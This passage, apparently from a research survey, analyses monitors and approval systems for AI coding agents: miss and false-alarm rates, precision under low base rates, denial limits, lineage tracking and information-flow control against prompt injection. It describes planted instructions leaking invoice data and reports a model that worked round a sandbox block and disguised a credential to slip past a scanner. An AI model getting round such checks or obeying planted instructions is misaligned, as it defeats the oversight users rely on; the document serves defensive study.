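This is again a reduction of about 70%, but the agreement with the Codex test may be a coincidence, because the models, tasks and attacks all differ. Zhu and colleagues used their own reviewer in every product, so the result applies to the general idea of model review and not to auto mode or Codex's reviewer.

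### Which figure answers which question

Nearly all of these tests used dangerous requests that had been collected or invented in advance, mostly for coding and system maintenance, and had someone other than the user decide which were harmful. No test measures recall in everyday use. Measuring it would require people to check a large sample of the requests the reviewer allowed, including the many that looked fine.

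| Question | Closest figure | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the reviewer miss overreach that a colleague would notice? | 17% (Anthropic), 9.7% (OpenAI) | 52 cases; synthetic cases |
| How often does it miss an attempt to steal data? | 5.7% (Anthropic) | Synthetic cases from the developer |
| How often does it miss attacks designed to fool it? | 7% (Apollo Research) | Includes attacks used to repair it |
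| How often does it miss a breach of limits the user never stated? | 54–93% (Yang and colleagues) | The answer key contains rules the reviewer never received |
| How often does it miss a breach of limits the user stated in full? | 8–26% (Yang and colleagues) | Limits copied from the answer key |

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers and its regraded sessions offer evidence on whether a reviewer model is safer than a person clicking through prompts. In the regraded sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. These percentages measure how often harm occurred, not the share of bad requests that were missed.

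The figures for data theft and deliberate attacks suggest that a current reviewer would probably stop the password upload. An attacker who has the agent delete a colleague's old files during a clean-up would face a much weaker check, closer to the 54% to 93% figures. The user can strengthen that check by stating what the agent may touch. People may not do this without help, since most participants in Yan's study of permission rules avoided firm limits and asked the assistant to check with them instead.

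## How many false alarms does a monitor raise, and what happens after a flag?

Recall and miss rates describe how a monitor handles harmful requests. Someone responding to a flag needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare enough, most flags are false alarms even if the monitor is good.

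Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them left by two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 98% would be false. Catching fewer break-ins matters much less. If the first detector caught only 70% of them, the share of true alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited by its false alarm rate, not by its ability to recognise intrusions.

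### The calculation for approval requests

The same calculation works for an agent's requests:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor has the error rates from Anthropic's launch tests of auto mode. With both stages of the reviewer model, recall is 83% and the false positive rate is 0.4%. With the fast filter alone, recall is 93.4% and the false positive rate is 8.5%.

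| Harmful requests in 100,000 | Monitor | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 100 | Fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| 10 | Both stages | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 10 | Fast filter alone | 9 | 8,499 | 0.1% |

These calculations are only illustrative, because the recall and false positive rates come from different test sets. But they do show that reducing false positives would improve precision more than raising recall would. Halving the false positive rate would raise the two-stage precision from 17% to 29%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 20%.

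A published precision figure, the share of alerts that are real, means little without the base rate of harmful cases. *StepShield* (2026) reports that about 60% of a model judge's alerts were real, compared with 9% for a monitor that matched fixed patterns. The judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In that test, 8.1% of cases were rogue, a share that the paper calls realistic. At those rates of detection and false alarms, the judge's precision would be under 2% if one case in 1,000 were rogue.

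Axelsson worried that low precision would teach security staff to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He judged from these that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. In all four rows of the table, well over half the alarms are false. However, a flag from an agent's monitor doesn't have to go to a person, so low precision may be tolerable if a false alarm does little harm.

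### How many requests reach the monitor

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, in which the automated reviewer received 720 requests, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of the seven denied actions were harmful, so the reviewer's precision can't be calculated from this snapshot.

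A sandbox can also improve precision, because it keeps harmless actions away from the reviewer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and all 100 must cross the sandbox boundary. If the sandbox handled the same share of actions as in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer would receive only 7,200 requests. With auto mode's two-stage error rates, it would catch 83 harmful requests and raise about 28 false alarms, for a precision of about 75%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some harmful actions never leave the sandbox. The harmless requests that cross the boundary also look more like harmful ones, so the reviewer would probably misjudge more of them.

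If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. For example, they might let the agent write to one scratch folder or allow the exact command that runs the tests.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. At 0.4% per request, an agent that makes 100 harmless requests has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false denial, if the errors are independent. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a denial. False alarms alone could produce that figure at the same error rate if each session had about 26 reviewed requests, all harmless. Anthropic instead presents the figure as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. Someone would have to check a sample of the denials to tell the two explanations apart.

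### How often ordinary work runs into a rule

A denial shows that a request broke a rule or appeared to, which often happens in harmless work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks with different levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed connections only to a fixed list of internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them.

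Under the strictest policy, the agents hit at least one block in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, or about a third. The share was 14% where the task's standard solution still worked, 52% where the agent had to find another solution, and 68% where the policy made the task impossible. Five tasks accounted for just over half of all blocked actions.

These figures show that a policy poorly matched to the work can produce many denials without any attacker. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not add task-specific domains to the permitted list. An employer who wants fewer false alarms would list the domains the work needs. The figures can't be used to estimate the base rate of harmful requests, because the agents were doing assigned work and learned of each limit by running into it, and no reviewer judged whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

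### Responses to a flag

The least disruptive response to a flag is to warn the agent and let the work continue. Claude Code does this when one agent delegates part of a job to another. A reviewer model checks the second agent's full history before its results go back, because planted instructions may have hijacked it along the way. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a security warning to the results instead of discarding them. A false alarm then leads to little more than unnecessary caution, but after a correct flag the first agent may still use the results despite the warning.

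A denial prevents the action, but the agent can usually carry on. Anthropic estimates that a false denial leads to a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of seven denials ended this way. A denial is more disruptive when it blocks the only easy route. In *Permission Denied*, the agents' success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% on the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and even successful runs needed 26% more tokens. Those blocks came from the operating system and gave only an ordinary error message, so a denial with a useful reason might be less disruptive.

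Codex returns the reviewer's rationale to the agent. But in most Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the agent receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the reviewer model now scores severity instead of writing an explanation. This gives an honest agent less guidance on what would be acceptable. It may still be an advantage, because a manipulated agent learns less about what the reviewer objected to, although Anthropic does not give that as the reason.

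Asking the user is more disruptive, because the work waits for an answer and each extra prompt adds to approval fatigue. Claude Code and Codex therefore deny first and let the user reverse the decision afterwards. In Claude Code, the user can open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry. In Codex, an override covers only one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied, so a hurried approval does not become a standing permission. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account when it checks the action again, but can still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

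Stopping the whole session is even more disruptive, especially if the agent has been working for hours and the user is away. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for an internal model built to work for very long periods. The monitor follows the whole run, and if it detects signs that the model is getting round a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user. The user can inspect the work and resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to cause fewer needless interruptions, but doesn't report a false alarm rate.

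Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much it matters whether a flag triggers a review or stops the agent. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A small classifier read the second agent's internal activity before each reply and estimated whether it was about to give in. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, the classifier caught 31 of 38 leaks, and about three-quarters of its flags were false alarms. This could be acceptable if each flag sent one call to a reviewer, but if each flag stopped the agent, 59% of the episodes without a leak would have ended early.

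Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that would stop only about 5% of those harmless episodes, but it caught only 26% of the leaking ones. Even 26% is a favourable figure, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test data. A strict threshold chosen on the training episodes flagged 29% of new harmless episodes. The experiment was small and its scenarios were very similar, but the trade-off would apply to any monitor that scores many calls in one session.

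Raghav therefore proposes two thresholds, a lenient one for sending a call to review and a strict one for stopping the agent. The second reviewer should have information that the first lacked. When Raghav stopped an agent only if a text-based check of the same input agreed with the classifier, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, one fewer than the classifier alone. For an approval request, the extra information could be a report of what the command would change, which greatly improved the reviewer in the experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues.

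Of the possible responses to a flag, sending it to a security team takes the most effort, but the team can also do the most if the flag is correct. OpenAI has such a process for its internal coding agents, though its monitor worked only after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and incident response teams. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate, and many came from employees deliberately testing the system. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, ten million harmless runs would have produced 40,000 false alerts. An operator who wants to involve a security team therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one who only wants the agent to try something else.

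### When repeated denials stop the agent

Deciding how to respond to a flag was a problem before AI agents existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is wasteful when most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on a waiting time. Coding agents use a related compromise, in which a single denial disrupts little and a more disruptive response comes only after several denials.

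Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Users cannot change either limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any approved action resets the count of consecutive denials, but the session total continues until it reaches its limit. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action in the prompt.

Auto-review in Codex also stops after three denials in a row, but its second limit is 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. Both limits apply within a turn, which is the work an agent does in response to one message. When it reaches a limit, Codex displays a warning and ends the turn. Because the second limit counts only recent denials, occasional false alarms in a very long turn don't trigger it. Claude Code's session total includes every denial, so at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent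 would reach 20 after about 5,000 reviewed requests.

The limits matter because a reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes offers less protection against an agent that keeps asking. If the reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions and judges each attempt independently, it has a 43% chance of approving at least one of three attempts and a 98% chance of approving at least one of 20. For data theft, where the miss rate was 5.7%, the chance over three attempts is 16%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that has refused something once will probably refuse a similar request, but an agent still should not have unlimited attempts.

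Unattended runs are harder to handle because nobody is there to answer a prompt. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached a limit. In the current version, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working unless the operator has set up another way to answer prompts. This avoids losing a night's work to a false alarm, but it also lets the agent keep making requests after the point where a supervised session would have paused. Claude Code can run an operator's own program after each denial, and that program could count denials and alert someone.

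### What a run of denials means

Repeated denials are themselves an anomaly, and could be strong evidence that an agent is pursuing something it should not. If false alarms were independent and the monitor had a 0.4% chance of denying each harmless request, it would deny three in a row about once in 16 million times. With 83% recall, it would deny three harmful requests in a row 57% of the time, so three denials would then almost certainly mean that the requests were harmful.

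But false alarms are not independent. If the reviewer model has not been told that a storage service belongs to the company, it may refuse every upload there for the same reason, so the second and third denials add almost no evidence to the first. In Raghav's results, false alarms stopped 59% of the harmless episodes. Independent errors would have stopped about 69%, but the flags were concentrated in fewer episodes. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer model lacks information about their systems.

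Software can also retry without any decision by the agent. In *Permission Denied*, runs that hit the network restriction had 10.5 network denials on average, and one run had 171. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach an already blocked destination. They could not separate deliberate retries from automatic ones, because package installers commonly retry failed connections. Nothing retried after errors that looked final, such as an attempt to write to a read-only disk. A clearly permanent denial may therefore produce fewer meaningless repeats.

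Reviewer failures can also cause a run of failed requests from an agent that has not been manipulated. If the reviewer times out repeatedly, the agent's requests fail even though nobody has judged them unsafe. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. In Claude Code, a separate safety check sometimes blocks the reviewer model from processing a request. The action does not run, but the denial does not count towards either limit.

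OpenAI's long-running model provides two examples, neither involving an attacker, of the more suspicious kind of retry, where an agent pursues the same aim by another route. In one, the user had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a way around it. Earlier models had given up at that point. In the other, a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Counting denials might not have caught either case, because a successful workaround produces no further denial. A monitor should therefore also check whether the next approved action achieves what was just refused.

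When a stopping rule hands the session to a person, that person most needs to know what the denied requests had in common. Twelve identical requests to a package server during installation probably call for a change in the settings, while three different ways of sending the same file to an unknown address call for an investigation. Claude Code can help with the settings change. After several denials, it may offer to draft a list of trusted systems, based partly on the destinations in commands the agent has run recently. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, and should read it first because it could include a destination that a manipulated agent has already used.

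## Can a monitor catch a request that is harmful only because of earlier steps?

A monitor may need to see what the agent did before a request, because a request that looks ordinary can complete something the user has forbidden. Someone who takes over a stopped session has to review the same history.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, and after reading it the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already permitted the sending tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A monitor that checks only the tool, recipient and file name lets the request through, and the auditor receives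 the data the user wanted to withhold.

The paper calls a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed call and its arguments alone, as with a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the call to earlier events or to the data that went into a file.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that more accurate checks of single steps cannot solve this problem. Suppose one agent has filled report.csv with totals and another with raw rows. Both make the same request, so a monitor that receives only the request must give both the same answer. Opening the attachment would help here, but not if the restricted data looks like any other data, as with the pay guidance in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder.

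Kurady and colleagues list four types of violation, one of which is the cumulative sum violation. For example, if a company requires a manager's signature for spending above $5,000, an agent could spend $5,400 without one by making six purchases of $900. To catch this, a monitor needs a running total rather than a record of where data came from.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by the evidence needed to check them. A monitor can check some from the current call alone. Others depend on data from earlier in the run, or on how recently something happened. A last group depends on the meaning of free text, which the paper's monitors cannot judge. The auditor rule depends on both history and meaning, because checking it requires knowing where the report's contents came from and whether they still count as "summary totals".

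### Tracing a file back to its sources

The invoice paper proposes an approval system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It relies on lineage, a record of which data went into each file or message.

A recorder first logs every call the agent makes, with its arguments, the files or accounts involved and the observed effects. It does not use the agent's description of its work. The paper assumes that an attacker can control what the agent reads but cannot alter this record or the user's policy.

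The monitor then updates the lineage whenever the agent reads, transforms or shares something. A new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs:

lineage(new file) ⊇ lineage(input 1) ∪ … ∪ lineage(input k)

The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's lineage contains at least everything on the right, so the agent can't remove a file's sensitive ancestry by copying the file or giving it a harmless name.

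Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the action's combined effect and compares it with the user's policy. It returns "unknown" if the lineage needed to judge the action is incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the policy, and "allowed" otherwise. The monitor checks for completeness first, so it does not treat missing evidence as permission.

In the invoice case, the recorder logs that the agent selected raw rows and wrote them to report.csv. The file is therefore tracked as derived from raw rows, and the proposed email would send it to someone who is allowed to receive only totals. The monitor returns "violation", even though the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

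But the correct report would have the same ancestors, because the totals come from the raw rows. A monitor that blocked every file derived from those rows would block the email the user asked for. The policy in this system can therefore also specify permitted transformations, and the monitor checks how the agent derived the file. This check is easy if the agent used a standard tool to add up a column. If the agent ran its own script, the recorder may show only that the rows went in and a file came out.

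Inheritance can also cause a false alarm when the sensitive input did not affect the result. An agent might open the raw rows to check the currency and then write a cover letter with no figures. The letter would still inherit the rows' ancestry. The paper allows these false alarms so that sensitive ancestry never disappears unnoticed.

### Showing people the consequence

The same lineage can help a person decide whether to approve a request. In the paper's user study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen.

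| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked in a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

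In the invoice case, the reviewer can read in the consequence statement, just above the decision buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The reviewer can also open the log entries that support the statement. The screen does not mark the request as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the request with the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The full log and the consequence statement contained the same facts, and there were 39 harmful approvals out of 120 with the log and 29 out of 120 with the statement. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction from using the statement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement may therefore have had no effect on approvals, although people decided about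 five seconds faster with it.

When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. This is disappointing, because the statement is meant to spare people from tracing such connections themselves. A single sentence may leave out too much when data has passed through several files. The paper suggests a small diagram of the data's lineage or a step-by-step derivation instead.

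Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with an ordinary prompt. Their task was also easier than most users' because they had only 12 requests to judge and half were harmful. In normal work, with many more prompts and very few attacks, fatigue would probably make the results worse. The study used only correct consequence statements. A monitor that traced the wrong file could produce a false statement that sounded certain, and nobody has tested whether reviewers using this screen would notice.

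### Letting the monitor block the request

A separate test measured how well the monitor finds violations by itself. It used 120 points in scripted runs where the next action would break the policy. The monitor raised an alert at 107 of them (89.2%), returned "unknown" at 6 and missed 7. It caught 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. At 120 matching points where the next action was harmless, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" at 2.

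The paper reports a precision of 95.5%, but half of its test cases were violations. If one request in 1,000 were a violation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

When the monitor could block actions, it prevented most of the harm. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%) without the monitor and in 6 (5.0%) with it. For a second agent, on Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. These runs repeated only 24 attack scenarios, and the small models attempted harmful actions in about half of them. A stronger agent might attempt fewer, so the monitor would have less to prevent.

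The test also shows which parts of the monitor matter. The figures here are for the Llama agent.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 |
| Without lineage links | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without the state built up over earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 |
| With an incomplete event record | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 |

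Without the state from earlier steps, the monitor caught only a fifth of the cumulative violations, which supports Kurady and colleagues' argument. General warnings about sensitive actions were a poor substitute for the user's own restriction and tripled the false alerts.

When the record was incomplete, unauthorised actions rose only slightly, from 6 to 8 in 120 runs, because the monitor also blocked everything it marked "unknown". But completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%. The paper suggests sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This would preserve more legitimate work but create more prompts.

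Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced its recall on cumulative violations to 75% and doubled unauthorised actions to 12. These attacks followed a fixed strategy, so an attacker who learned from each refusal might do better.

### Enforcing the rule without asking anyone

Lineage tracking borrows from information-flow control, an older method in computer security. The software attaches labels to data, carries them with the data as it moves, and checks them before each consequential action. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this method to AI agents and can refuse a tool call without consulting a person or a reviewer model.

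*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content such as emails. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

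In the invoice case, the privileged model would write its plan without reading the supplier's note, so the note could not add a step that copies raw rows. The note could still corrupt a value, for example by causing the quarantined model to return the rows themselves when the plan calls for totals. The tags are meant to catch this, because the auditor is not an authorised reader of the rows.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read text derived from both files.

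One basic rule allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If the planning model read a stranger's email directly, the first rule would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. An agent told to schedule any meeting requested by email must at least find out whether there is a request. FIDES can get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model. A single bit is very unlikely to carry a planted instruction, so the policy can let the agent act on it. A similar rule might release invoice totals as a fixed set of numbers but block free text.

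*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes another way to release derived data. A checker receives two fixed inputs and can answer only "safe" or "blocked". This limits what an attacker can do to the checker, and the paper reports very low leakage. However, the checker can still approve a release by mistake, which strict labels avoid.

These systems mainly protect against manipulation, and some versions would miss the same leak if the agent caused it by accident. A common policy blocks confidential data from leaving unless the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence, in which case the user is assumed to have intended the transfer. An agent that carelessly put raw rows in the report could satisfy this rule. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that a defender can catch such cases by removing the exception, but may then face more approval requests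 for harmless work.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, while none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

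FIDES completed far fewer harmless tasks than the unprotected agent. With the four areas weighted equally, the unprotected agent completed 84% on average, while FIDES completed 61% with its policy checks off and 50% with them on. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore came from the model's difficulty in working with hidden variables. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

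Better models can't fix the remaining task failures. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy requires FIDES to block the resulting payment because an untrusted file influenced it, even though the user wanted the payment made.

Later tests also suggest that CaMeL is slow and fails to complete many harmless tasks, though most of these tests come from people proposing alternatives. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In a test on 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per case on average, about 13 times as long as an agent without a defence.

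In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which makes the agent write its actions as programs and checks them against a policy. They used AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but only about 15% more with them off.

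Every model in this comparison resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policies, so an operator might question whether the added protection justifies the drop in completed tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested ELBA under a worst-case assumption, forcing any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. Depending on the model, the policies also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 out of 735 to 294–351. This is good evidence that the policies stop attacks even when the model obeys a planted instruction, but it doesn't show how often a current model would obey one.

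### When labels spread too far

These restrictions are burdensome partly because they spread. Once an agent has handled a confidential file, its later messages and files inherit the restriction, and so does the work of other agents that receive them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated thousands of tasks in which several agents shared the work, and counted the tool calls that ran with a sensitive label or introduced one.

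The labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of passing messages through others. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Using more agents reduced the spread too, but in densely connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. The labels still spread in every arrangement, including the one Gregory and colleagues treated as ideal for each task. They conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models and treated every sensitive call as a potential loss, so it shows how restrictions spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

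Labels can also be lost when data passes between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can receive untrusted data from another agent as if it were a trusted instruction. Their remedy keeps such data separate from instructions. This reduces the number of tasks completed, but by less with stronger models.

Checking the plan in advance can avoid some wasted work. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a check of the entire plan before any tool runs. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the check returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the planning model can revise the plan. The check covers paths that might never occur, so it can reject safe plans. CaMeL's checks during the run still handle rules that depend on actual data.

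*APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps the agent recover after a blocked transfer instead of abandoning the task. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in the paper's tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Asking only when the rules cannot decide

A system can also turn a blocked call into an approval request. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that information-flow control looks much better when this is allowed. Earlier tests compared protected agents that could never ask for approval with unprotected agents that acted as if a person had approved everything. Many products ask a person before each consequential action, so the researchers counted how many of these requests the labels could make unnecessary.

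On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, counting only the tasks it completed. FIDES needed 18.8, with a similar completion rate. PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own agent, builds on FIDES but also receives the policies, so it can take them into account when planning. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

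PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. For an email with ten tasks, one answer replaces ten prompts, which saves the user a lot of attention. But a single mistake becomes more serious. If someone has planted an eleventh task in the email, a user who vouches for the whole message allows that one too.

Flowsh applies the method to shell commands. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. File changes stay in a temporary layer until Flowsh has checked them against the policy. Flowsh checks network requests before they are sent, because they can't be undone. It stores the labels with the files, so a restriction still applies if the agent uses a file in a later session.

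Flowsh also produces false alarms because of how files inherit labels. It treats opening a file as reading all of it. If a command writes a public file and then opens a secret one, the public file still inherits the secret label.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Both used GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent model.

| Test | Approvals per completed task, sandbox | Approvals per completed task, Flowsh | Tasks completed, sandbox | Tasks completed, Flowsh |
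|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 6.7 | 1.2 | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 9.7 | 0.4 | 77.5% | 67.8% |

In 39 of 45 attacked runs, the first approval that Flowsh requested was for the attack itself, so the approver had not already seen a series of harmless requests, which should leave them more attentive. In another set of runs, without an approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office tasks.

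Without an approver, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, as the invoice task does, but all 24 of the other runs. When an approver was added, it completed 21 of the 27, with about 2.5 approvals per completed run. However, the approver was a program that always answered correctly, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether information about data flows helps real people decide what to approve.

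## Which manipulated requests will a monitor still miss, and what limits the damage?

Lineage tracking helps because it gives the monitor a fact that the request does not contain. If a monitor lacks the fact that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, neither a different threshold nor a better model will make up for it. A standard result in statistics quantifies this limit.

### How much any monitor can catch

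The monitor's view of a request is everything it receives about that request, including the command, any messages from the user, and the baseline if there is one. The total variation distance measures how much the views of harmful requests differ from those of harmless ones. For any set of views, the share of harmless requests whose views are in the set can be subtracted from the share of harmful requests whose views are. The distance is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if every view is equally common in both groups and 1 if no view occurs in both.

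A monitor flags a certain set of views. Its recall is the share of harmful requests in that set, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests in it. The difference between the two therefore cannot exceed the largest possible difference:

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives this bound and notes that it covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. The bound holds at every threshold, because changing the threshold only changes which views the monitor flags.

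Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode at launch. Recall can then be at most 10.4%. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the monitor would catch at most about 10 of them and raise about 400 false alarms.

A real monitor may do much worse. Suppose the only useful sign is an unfamiliar destination, which appears in 30% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, so the distance is again 0.1. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar destination has a recall of 30%, but it also flags 20% of harmless requests. It could flag only 0.4% of harmless requests by picking one in 50 unfamiliar destinations at random, but its recall would fall to 0.6%. To get close to 10.4% recall at that rate, it would need a sign that about a tenth of harmful requests carry and harmless ones almost never do.

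### What more context can change

The limit depends on what the monitor can see, so giving it more information can raise the limit. In the experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the distance between the dangerous tasks and their harmless twins was 0 until the reviewer received a report of what each command changed. With the report, the reviewer blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones, so the distance must have been at least 0.83.

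*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that a monitor can do no better than chance, even with access to the agent's internal activity, when the single fact that makes an action unauthorised is missing from everything the agent has read so far. In that case, the agent behaves exactly as it would if the action were allowed. The paper concludes that a check before the action has to fetch the missing fact.

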